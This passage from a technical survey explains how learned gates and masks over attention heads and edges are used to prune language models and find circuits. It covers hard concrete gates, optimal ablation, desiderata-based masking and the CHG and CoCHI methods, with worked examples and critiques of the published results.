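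Gradient descent can't minimise this count directly. A gate of 0.4 and a gate of 0.001 both count as one open gate, so a small change to either leaves the count the same. The count's slope is zero everywhere except where a gate reaches 0, where the count jumps and the slope is undefined.

### The hard concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by making the gates random. L0 is the number of nonzero values. Each gate is open with some probability, and the expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly. They used the method to remove parts of networks during training, but the same gate can be attached to an attention head.

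The task loss needs a slope too, and a gate that jumps at random between 0 and 1 doesn't provide one. An earlier method, the concrete distribution, draws a number between 0 and 1 that depends smoothly on a learned parameter, but the number is never exactly 0. Louizos and colleagues stretch its range slightly past both ends and clip whatever falls outside. The result is the hard concrete gate. Each gate has one learned number, $\log \alpha$ (unrelated to the injection weight $\alpha$ in SITE), and each training step sets the gate as follows:

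1. Draw a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \text{sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$. The temperature $\beta$ controls how often $s$ falls near 0 or 1.
3. Stretch $s$ to the range from $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, which gives $\bar s = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$.
4. Clip the result, so that $G = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s))$.

In one example, Louizos and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. With these settings and $\log\alpha = 0$, four draws give:

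| $u$ | $s$ | Stretched value | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | −0.085 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 1.085 | 1 |

The probability that the gate is open has a simple formula, so the full loss for attention heads is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(G)\big] + \lambda \sum_{\ell, j} \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha_{\ell j} - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

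The first term is the average task loss over the random draws, which training estimates from one or a few draws at a time. The second is the expected number of open gates multiplied by $\lambda$, the penalty per open gate. With the settings above, a gate is open with probability $\text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha + 1.2)$, which is 0.77 when $\log\alpha = 0$.

For the head from the first example, with $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.3$ gives a gate of 0.086. There, the task loss falls by about 4.6 per unit of gate, and the gate rises by 0.31 per unit of $\log\alpha$, so the task loss falls by about 1.45 per unit of $\log\alpha$. The penalty rises by only $0.8 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 = 0.14$ per unit of $\log\alpha$, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises $\log\alpha$ from 0 to 0.13. On a draw of $u = 0.9$, clipping holds the gate at 1, so the task loss does not change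 with $\log\alpha$, and the penalty lowers $\log\alpha$ by 0.014. Over many draws, this head's gate opens. For a head that has no effect on the answer, only the penalty changes $\log\alpha$, which falls at every step.

| $\log\alpha$ | Gate is exactly 0 | Gate is in between | Gate is exactly 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| 0 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% |

After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and compute the gate by stretching and clipping $\text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)$ as before. With these settings, the final gate is exactly 0 if $\log\alpha$ is below −2.4 and exactly 1 if it is above 2.4.

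The count penalty only ever pushes gates towards 0, so irrelevant and interfering heads both end up closed, whereas CHG's two-sided penalty separates them.

### Pruning a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, started from a fully trained translation model and attached hard concrete gates to the 48 heads of its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. For English to Russian on news-style text, 10 of these heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points.

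Almost every gate ended fully open or fully closed, although no term in the loss explicitly rewards opening a gate. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which discourages middle values. When a useful head's gate is near the middle, the head's contribution varies randomly from batch to batch, and raising $\log\alpha$ makes it more reliable.

The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions. Some attend to the previous or next word, some link a verb to its subject or object, and one in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. Each of these functions was still present when 17 heads were left.

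However, Voita and colleagues continued to train the encoder's parameters along with the gates. They kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for removed encoder heads. As the number of heads shrank, functions moved between them, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The remaining heads therefore show where a retrained encoder can perform these functions, which may differ from where the original encoder performed them.

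Two theoretical papers suggest why so many heads are removable. In the simplified attention model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), pruning could remove nearly all heads beyond one per hidden feature in the data. The paper's evidence for such clean specialisation comes from modified softmax functions that let irrelevant heads lower their attention scores, so ordinary language models may behave differently. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), dividing the total key size among several heads reduces interference between the relations they encode, but a head with too few dimensions can't represent its relation properly.

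### Choosing the number of heads in advance

With a hard concrete gate, the researcher sets a penalty $\lambda$ for keeping a head and finds out afterwards how many heads remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that number difficult to control. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut it from 30 to 11, but a higher $\lambda$ sometimes left more heads. They never kept more than 117 heads, however small they made $\lambda$.

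One method keeps exactly $K$ heads. Each head has a learned weight $w_h$. During training, the method adds Gumbel noise to each weight and selects the $K$ heads with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing heads one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{w_h}$. Heads with low weights still get selected occasionally, so training can raise their weights if they turn out to be useful.

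Selecting the highest totals is another jump with no slope, so Li and colleagues replace it with $K$ rounds of softmax. Each round divides one unit of gate among the heads, mostly to the head with the highest total, and then lowers each head's total according to the share it received. Suppose three heads have totals of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise, $K$ is 2, and the softmax temperature is 0.5:

| Head's total | First round | Second round | Gate |
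| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.126 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.748 | 0.866 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.126 | 0.142 |

The gates always add up to $K$. Li and colleagues gradually lower the temperature during training, which brings each gate closer to 0 or 1. When they kept the temperature constant, the selection never settled on one set of heads.

The straight-through estimator is a simpler option that rounds the weights during the forward pass and ignores the rounding during the backward pass. Suppose the head from the first example has a stored weight of 0.4, which rounds to a gate of 0. The model runs without the head, and the slope of the loss at a gate of 0 is −5.8. Training applies this slope to the stored weight as if it had not been rounded. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weight rises to about 0.52 and the gate jumps to 1. The slope at a gate of 1 is almost zero, so even a mild penalty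 brings the weight back below 0.5 and the gate closes again. Louizos and colleagues rejected the method because its gradients are biased in this way. Li and colleagues tested a version that selects exactly $K$ heads. It matched their Gumbel method until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained, and it was easier to implement.

When $K$ is fixed, a single training run can't show how many heads a task needs. To find out, a researcher has to train with several values of $K$ and see where performance drops.

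### What a single gradient misses

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ranked heads without learning any weights. They measured how sensitive the loss is to each gate while the gates are at 1:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial G_h}\right|$$

Computing this score for every head takes one forward and one backward pass per example. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads first, 10% of the total at a time. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a large English-to-French model, and about 40% in BERT, a model that processes text but doesn't generate it, before performance noticeably suffered. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

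The ranking worked better than one based on ablating each head alone. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 single ablations changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. The formula takes an absolute value, so a harmful head can score as highly as a helpful one.

The slope at 1 can also underestimate what a head contributes. In the first example, the slope is −0.007, so the gradient predicts that removing the head would raise the loss by 0.007. The actual rise is 1.31, about 180 times as much. The model is so confident with the gate open that closing it slightly barely changes the loss. Learning the gate reveals the effect because training recomputes the slope as the gate moves away from 1.

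Repeated optimisation can also detect redundant heads like those in the two-gate toy model, because random gates sometimes close one of the pair. A gradient taken with every gate at 1 misses such heads, although recalculating the scores as heads are removed can partly compensate. According to Li and colleagues, Michel and colleagues recalculated the scores at intervals. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recalculates them at every step, on the grounds that they become outdated as the model's gradients and representations shift. It still scores the remaining heads with all their gates at 1.

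Li and colleagues compared the two approaches without retraining the model during pruning. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, froze it, and learned the head weights with about as much computation as the gradient ranking needs. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, accuracy stayed above 70% using the learned weights but fell below 50% using Michel and colleagues' gradient ranking. A German-to-English translation model with 24 of its 72 heads left scored above 20 BLEU with the learned weights and about 0 with the gradient ranking.

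Training the model's parameters together with the head weights improved the results again, and BERT lost only 5.5 percentage points with 12 heads left. Voita and colleagues therefore probably owe part of their success to retraining the encoder, and a frozen model is likely to need more heads.

### What replaces a removed head

All of these methods set a removed head's output to zero. A gate can instead blend the output with a replacement value $r$, as SITE does with its stored task activations. If the gate is used to test what the model loses without a head, $r$ should carry no information about the current prompt.

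Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a head's output can harm the model's performance in two ways. It deletes what the head computed from the prompt, and it may insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion shows what the head was contributing, because spoofing can cause errors of its own, for example when a resampled output carries a name from another sentence.

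To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a := r),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M(x; a := r)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $r$. The constant is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the expected losses of constants.

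They tested the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each output with the one from a matched sentence with different names.

| | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the counterfactual ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |
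| Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |

For the median component, optimal ablation does 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation does, and Li and Janson attribute the rest of zero ablation's damage to spoofing. The two methods also rank components differently, so masks trained with different replacement values should select different heads.

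A learned constant can hide task information. Suppose a head contributes the same "give the opposite" signal on every antonym prompt. A constant learned on antonym prompts alone, or the mean over those prompts, will reproduce this signal exactly, and the head will seem not to matter. Zero ablation would reveal this head, but with the same false positives as in CHG. Learning the constant on prompts from many tasks, or taking the mean over them, would remove most of the task signal and keep whatever the head contributes regardless of the task.

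### Masks on the connections between components

Li and Janson also learned masks, but applied them to edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another's input. An edge mask can stop a head from influencing one later head while leaving its other effects intact, which a gate on the whole head can't do.

Their method, uniform gradient sampling, keeps an estimate $\theta$ of the probability that an edge belongs in the selected set. On each example, it sets the edge's gate to a random value between 0 and 1 with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, and otherwise to exactly 0 or 1. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the gate is fractional on 25% of examples, 0 on 37.5% and 1 on 37.5%. If $\theta$ is 0.9, these figures are 9%, 5.5% and 85.5%. Training updates $\theta$ using only the examples on which the gate was fractional.

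Averaging slopes at uniformly random points between 0 and 1 gives the total change in loss as the gate goes from 0 to 1. For the head in the first example, the slope is −5.8 at 0 and −0.007 at 1, but the full effect of opening the gate is the average, −1.31. The method therefore estimates the effect of removing an edge completely while other edges are also randomly on or off.

On the sentences about Mary and John, it gave a lower loss at every circuit size than hard concrete masks, gradient attribution, and ACDC, a search that removes edges one at a time. It found a set of 385 edges, 52% fewer than ACDC needed for a comparable loss.

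The replacement value affected these results too. With sets of 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The replacement value also affected how learned circuits compared with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best learned circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other types, learned circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84% to 85% lower.

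### Learned masks compared with patching and gradients

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of finding circuits in four language models. For circuits of different sizes, it measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer each circuit preserves. A score of 0 means the circuit matches the full model at every size. The only learned-mask method it tests is uniform gradient sampling on edges, which needed too much memory for the larger models. The table shows the three settings where this method ran. "Colour questions" are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object.

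| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edges by one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Edges by averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Components by one gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Components by averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

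The gradient methods estimate the effect of patching each edge without running a separate test for each one. Averaging gradients over five points between the clean and the altered input captures some of the curvature that a single gradient misses, and in Qwen it lowered the score on the names task from 0.15 to 0.02. These methods still assess each edge separately, whereas learned masks account for many edges at once, but the masks did no better here.

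Mueller and colleagues were surprised that exact patching did poorly in Qwen. They suggest this may be because it tests edges one at a time and because it is slow, so they used fewer examples. The learned mask's weak result on the colour questions may also be due to a lack of data, since that task has only 110 training examples.

The score may also obscure what learned masks do best. It averages over every circuit size from 0 to 100% of the edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of that range. Li and Janson found the advantage of learned masks by comparing circuits of the same size, including very small ones.

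One entry in a follow-up competition combined the two approaches. It used averaged gradients to set the starting value of $\log\alpha$ for each edge, then trained the mask from there (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). It scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07 in the three settings above, and did much better on the colour questions than the earlier learned mask, which scored 0.20. Averaging its edge scores with those of three gradient methods reduced the 0.07 to 0.04. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric, and they did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

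Neither comparison includes a learned mask over heads. The component rows in the table cover heads and multilayer perceptrons, but only with gradient scores. Components are also at a disadvantage because the benchmark counts each one as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit of whole components can't be as small as one of selected edges. Components sometimes scored higher than edges on a second metric, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer even more strongly than the full model does. For the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged gradients scored 1.87 on components and at most 1.05 on edges. A head mask for that model would need only 1,024 learned numbers, so the memory limit that excluded edge masks should not prevent a test.

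## Choosing what the weights are optimised for

Hard concrete gates, fixed-size masks and edge masks are different ways to search for a good set of components, but the loss defines what counts as good. The same head can lower one loss and raise another. Researchers have used four kinds of target, which would select different heads on the antonym prompt that ends in "increase →":

| Target | Heads it would select |
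| --- | --- |
| The right answer, "decrease" | All heads that make "decrease" more likely, whether they infer the task, carry the word "increase" or produce its opposite |
| The unmodified model's own output | The same heads, plus any that make the model less confident or cause its mistakes |
| A counterfactual answer, such as "grow" when the examples show synonyms instead | Heads that carry the one thing the researcher changed, in this case the task |
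| Success when the prompt states the task, and failure when it only gives examples | Heads that the model needs for learning from examples but not for following an instruction |

### The right answer and the model's own output

The Learnable Task Vector, SITE and CHG all use the right answer as the target. Suppose the right answer is "decrease", and the intact model gives it a probability of 70% but would give it 90% without one head. Closing that head's gate lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.11, so training closes it.

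Now suppose the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the gated and intact models. With the gate open, the divergence is zero. Closing the gate raises it to about 0.15 (if a single wrong word has the remaining probability), so training keeps the gate open. The head does not help with antonyms, but it is part of how the model responds to the prompt. Similarly, if the intact model wrongly answers "grow", the gated model has to keep the heads responsible for the mistake to match its output.

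The two targets can lead to quite different results. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task about which object is in which box. One of their sets of heads scored 77%, while the intact model scored 66%. That set gives the right answer more often than the whole model, but it must fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on at least 11% of the prompts.

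Matching the original model's loss is a weaker requirement than matching its output, because two models can have the same average loss and still give different answers if one does better on some prompts and worse on others. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses the weaker requirement to find heads that a model can do without, as part of a study of how pruning reduces word-for-word recall of training text. The method learns binary gates with a straight-through estimator, starting with every head on. Its objective penalises the number of active heads and any rise in the loss beyond a permitted amount.

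The rule for choosing the final gates moves this method closer to the right-answer target. It keeps whichever gates had the lowest ratio of gated loss to original loss on any training batch. The ratio is 1 when every head is on, so a pruned set can have the lowest ratio only if its loss is lower than the full model's on the same batch. The rule may favour sets that remove interfering heads, or sets that happened to be evaluated on an easy batch.

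### Swapping one variable

A counterfactual target can separate the parts of a task, such as inferring "give the opposite" and carrying the word "increase", which neither earlier target does. Suppose an alternate prompt shows synonyms and ends in "big", and an experimenter patches some heads from that run into the original antonym run. If the heads carry the task, the model should give a synonym of "increase", such as "grow". If they carry the query word, it should give the opposite of "big", which is "small". If they carry the finished answer, it should give "large". Training towards each output would select a different set of heads.

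Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, introduced this approach, which is now known as desiderata-based component masking. A desideratum is a set of prompt pairs, each with the output that the model should give after patching. They tested it on LLaMA-13B with short arithmetic problems, looking for the components that copy the value of a variable $x$ to the last token before the model calculates with it. They used two desiderata, shown here with invented numbers for the original prompt "x = 61, y = 23, x + y =", whose answer is 84:

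| Desideratum | Change in the alternate prompt | Its answer | Target after patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value dependence | $x$ becomes 32 | 55 | 55 |
| Operation invariance | Plus becomes minus | 38 | 84 |

A component that carries only the value of $x$ should change the answer in the first row and leave it alone in the second.

The model has 1,600 attention heads and 40 multilayer perceptrons, and each gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. At the last token, the method blends the component's output with its output on the alternate prompt:

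$$a_i \leftarrow w_i\,a_i + (1-w_i)\,a_i^{\text{alt}}$$

This is SITE's blend with $1-w$ in place of $\alpha$, except that the inserted activation comes from one alternate prompt rather than an average over many. Writing $z^{\text{alt}}$ and $z^{\text{orig}}$ for the logits of the two prompts' answers, the loss is in outline

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{value}}\big[z^{\text{alt}} - z^{\text{orig}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{operation}}\big[z^{\text{alt}} - z^{\text{orig}}\big] + \lambda R(w)$$

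The first term rewards a switch to the alternate answer when $x$ changes, and the second penalises a switch when the operation changes. The last term penalises each patch by roughly the square root of its strength. Patching two components at half strength gives a penalty of 1.41, while patching one completely gives a penalty of 1, so the term favours a few complete patches. After training, Davies and colleagues rounded each weight to 0 or 1, which usually made little difference.

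They trained on only 90 examples and tested on another 90, scoring just the first digit of the answer. They also trained a mask without operation invariance and tested both masks on multiplication, which was not in the training data for either mask.

| Components patched | Value dependence | Operation invariance | Value dependence, multiplication | Operation invariance, multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
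| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten, trained on value dependence alone | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten, trained on both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

Removing one term from the loss moved the apparent location of the task from attention heads in the middle of the model to multilayer perceptrons near the end. With both desiderata, the mask selected nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and one multilayer perceptron in layer 27. With value dependence alone, it selected ten multilayer perceptrons, nine of them in layers 27 to 36. The perceptron in layer 27 was the only component in both sets. Davies and colleagues suggest that the late perceptrons write the finished result, which changes with both $x$ and the operation.

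The results for multiplication are good evidence that the nine heads and one perceptron carry a value that several operations can use. But neither desideratum, as described, changes $y$, so a head that copies every number in the prompt would pass both tests. A third desideratum could change $y$ and require the original answer. The number of components also depends on the penalty. Davies and colleagues set it so that the mask kept about ten components, roughly the fewest that did well on both tests.

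### Assigning roles to heads in entity tracking

Prakash and colleagues used the same method to work out what a known set of heads does. The task is to name the contents of one box, given a prompt that lists the objects in seven labelled boxes. They had already found 72 heads for this task in Llama-7B by path patching, which replaces a component's influence on one chosen later component rather than on the whole model. The heads form four groups, and the researchers trained three masks for each group.

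In a shortened version, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. Only its question varies:

| What the patched heads might carry | Box in the alternate question | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The object itself | B | Cup |
| The label in the question | Y | Pot |
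| The object's place in the list | C | Cross |

In the last row, the computer is third in the alternate list, so a head that carries only "third" should lead the model to answer with the third object in the original list, the cross. The cross is not the answer to either prompt, so this output is much more informative than a drop in accuracy.

The loss for each mask is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_i (1-w_i)$$

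with $\lambda = 0.01$. All 40 heads in the group that acts directly on the answer carry the object itself. In the two groups before it, 5 of 7 heads and 14 of 20 carry its position. The remaining five heads had no clear role under any of the three targets. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model finds an object mainly by passing its position from one group to the next, and then fetching whatever is there. The selected heads kept the same roles in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

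The penalty is very mild, since patching a head is worthwhile if it raises the target's logit by more than 0.01. This may partly explain why the mask selected all 40 heads in the last group. The loss also rewards a higher logit for the target even if the logits of wrong answers rise just as much. Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by using the difference between two logits.

Masks limited to known heads can't find heads that path patching missed, and there seem to be some. When Prakash and colleagues ablated the seven heads that pass position to the last token, the whole model still answered 23% of questions correctly, while the 72-head circuit answered 2% correctly. Backup heads might also explain this difference.

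"Position" is only an approximate description. Prakash and colleagues patched position heads from prompts with various changes and measured how often the model gave the expected object. Adding irrelevant text at the start barely changed this rate (35%), but mentioning three extra boxes before the relevant one reduced it to 20%, not far above the 14% expected by chance. They speculate that the model counts the pairs of boxes and objects, though they say this needs more work.

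### Keeping one ability and removing another

A counterfactual target requires the researcher to know what answer should follow from a swap. Contrastive CHG, which Nam and colleagues introduced alongside the basic method, requires only two versions of a task. It trains one set of gates to keep the model's performance on a dataset $D_R$ while removing it on a dataset $D_F$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathcal{L}(G; D_R, \lambda) - \mathcal{L}(G; D_F, \lambda)$$

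Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the full CHG loss, with a negative $\lambda$ that pushes gates towards 0.

As printed, this formula has no push at all. Both terms contain the same penalty, because the gates and $\lambda$ are the same, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(G; D_R) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(G; D_F)$$

The gate of a head that affects neither dataset would then stay near its starting value. Nam and colleagues may have intended to include the penalty only once. If so, irrelevant gates would close along with the gates of heads needed only for $D_F$. An experimenter would have to check Nam and colleagues' code before interpreting a closed gate.

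For antonyms, one version of the task gives ten word pairs, and the model has to infer the rule from them. The other states the rule, "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning", and adds one example. Both versions need the heads that produce the opposite of a word, so closing the gates of those heads would harm the ability that the gates are supposed to keep. Removing the ability to learn from examples should instead close the gates of heads that infer the rule from the word pairs.

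Nam and colleagues tested this in the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B on the six function-vector tasks. They fitted the gates to five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so the gates could not succeed by removing knowledge of particular answers. They held out each task in turn and ran the test in both directions.

Removing learning from examples on five tasks also removed it on the sixth, where accuracy with example prompts fell to zero. Removing the ability to follow instructions had a similar effect on instruction prompts. For turning singular nouns into plurals, the results were:

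| Ability removed on the other five tasks | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Following instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Learning from examples | 0% | 21% |

The ability that the gates were meant to keep often suffered too. Following instructions held up on three of the six held-out tasks (capital cities, French translation and the past tense), and learning from examples held up on four (capitalisation, French translation, the past tense and plurals). Neither ability held up on antonyms, so the heads that this method separates on other tasks don't separate cleanly on that one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the two abilities may be separable but that understanding a task and carrying it out may share some heads.

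The loss may also cause some of the damage. Reducing the right answer's probability on $D_F$ from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, although the model was already failing. Reducing it on $D_R$ from 90% to 20% raises the loss by 1.5, so the two changes together still lower the loss. Capping the reward for failure on $D_F$ would prevent this.

The success on held-out tasks shows that the closed heads do something common to the example prompts, but this may not be inferring the task. Those prompts are also longer and contain ten question-and-answer pairs, which the model has to get past to reach the query. Putting an instruction stating the task before the ten pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If the gates remove only the ability to infer the task, the model should succeed on these prompts.

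Nguyen and colleagues also combine two kinds of prompts in one loss, but their labels are easy to misread. They train the gates to increase the model's preference for answering on questions that have an answer and decrease it on questions that do not. They call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open when pushed towards 0. Suppose a head has no effect on answerable questions and lowers the preference for answering by 3 logits on unanswerable ones. Keeping this head reduces the loss, so its gate stays open and it counts as commitment-promoting, even though its only effect is to promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the classification reflects how a component's effect differs between the two kinds of question, rather than the direction of that effect.

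### Separate gates for confident errors

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CHG to reduce confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Its method, CoCHI, sorts a model's answers into four classes by whether they are right and whether the model gives them a probability of at least 50%. It then fits separate gates for each class, with the model's own answer as the target.

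When the model is confidently wrong, a "facilitating" head is therefore one that supports the wrong answer. This target uses only the answer the model chose, not its full prediction, so it doesn't preserve the model's confidence. A head that makes the model less sure of its choice counts as interfering under this loss, even if the choice is wrong.

CoCHI gives each head a necessary score, which is its gate value when the optimisation favours removing heads, and a sufficient score, which is its gate value when the optimisation favours keeping them. These descriptions match CHG's $G^-$ and $G^+$. But CoCHI labels a head as interfering if its necessary score is below 0.5 and its sufficient score is at least 0.5. CHG would class that head as irrelevant, because its gate closes when the optimisation favours removal and opens when it favours keeping. CoCHI instead classes a head as irrelevant when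 its gate stays closed in both fits, which CHG treats as a sign of interference.

The sign of the penalty doesn't match the description either. Ren and colleagues use essentially the same penalty as CHG, in which a positive $\lambda$ opens gates, but they describe the fit with $\lambda = +0.1$ as the one that suppresses heads. Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with this one, describe the sign correctly. The published CHG package may be the source of both discrepancies, since its description contains them too.

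The meaning of CoCHI's labels therefore depends on whether its code follows the description or the formula:

| Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed | Role in CHG | CoCHI label, following the description | CoCHI label, following the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Facilitating | Facilitating | Facilitating |
| High | Low | Irrelevant | Interfering | Irrelevant |
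| Low | Low | Interfering | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Low | High | None (rare) | Irrelevant | Interfering |

Neither version labels CHG's interfering heads as interfering. Facilitating heads keep their label in both versions, so the discrepancies don't affect which heads CoCHI attributes confident errors to.

An ablation gives another reason to doubt the labels. Ren and colleagues masked the heads labelled interfering for confident correct answers in Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell from about 0.60 to 0.43 ± 0.05. If these heads were interfering or irrelevant in CHG's sense, masking them should not have lowered accuracy much. The drop may be because CoCHI fits its 1,024 gates for each class to at most ten questions, so heads that seem dispensable on those questions may be needed in other subjects.

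Masking all the facilitating heads for confident errors gave an even worse accuracy of 0.20, slightly below chance. The heads that read the options and produce a letter probably support both right and wrong answers. Fitting the two classes separately doesn't exclude these shared heads. A contrastive loss that keeps correct answers while removing confident errors would be better suited to excluding them.

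The final method masks far fewer heads. It combines the facilitating heads for confident errors with the non-facilitating heads for confident correct answers, ranks them by the higher of their two scores, and removes only the top 8 or 10, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues evaluate it mainly by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They compare it with several methods, including temperature scaling, which rescales all the logits by one number and never changes the chosen answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the errors were:

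| Benchmark | Temperature scaling | CoCHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.037 ± 0.009 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.062 ± 0.011 | 0.052 ± 0.019 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medical licensing exams) | 0.120 ± 0.020 | 0.096 ± 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.035 ± 0.011 | 0.033 ± 0.001 |

CoCHI has the lower error on every benchmark, but the error bars overlap in all but one case. The exception is Gemma 2 9B on OpenBookQA, which had the clearest gain. Its error fell from 0.069 ± 0.012 to 0.043 ± 0.012, so the error bars are only just separate. Llama's accuracy on MMLU was 0.612 ± 0.063 with CoCHI and 0.601 ± 0.006 with temperature scaling, so the average barely changed but the results varied much more with CoCHI.

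These gains are weak evidence that the masked heads cause overconfidence. Ren and colleagues tried masking every number of heads from 1 to 20 and kept the number with the lowest calibration error, as long as accuracy fell by no more than 1%. Removing a few arbitrary heads might also make a model less confident, and the same search could find a number that happens to help. Their comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out, because its accuracy of 0.21 suggests that it removed many more than ten. Repeating the search with heads in random order would show how much the learned roles contribute.

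## How causal attribution differs from probing

Researchers fit probes and head weights in much the same way, by training parameters on a frozen model to reduce a loss, and they use both to pick out important heads. But a probe's loss doesn't depend on the model's output, whereas all the losses in the previous section depend on what the model outputs after an intervention. A probe measures what information a head's output contains, while a head weight measures how the model's answer changes when the head contributes more or less.

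### Two losses for one head

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a head carries the sentiment of a film review. They run the model on a set of reviews and record the head output $a_i$ for each one, with a label $z_i$ that is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. A linear probe estimates the probability that the review is positive as

$$p_i = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot a_i + b)$$

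Training adjusts $b$ and the entries of $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(\theta, b) = -\sum_i \big[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

A gate on the same head has CHG's task loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(G) = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i;\, G)$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer ("positive" or "negative") to prompt $x_i$, and the head contributes $G a_i$ instead of $a_i$.

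The slopes for a single review show the difference between the two methods:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}}{\partial \theta} = (p_i - z_i)\,a_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial G} = g_i \cdot a_i$$

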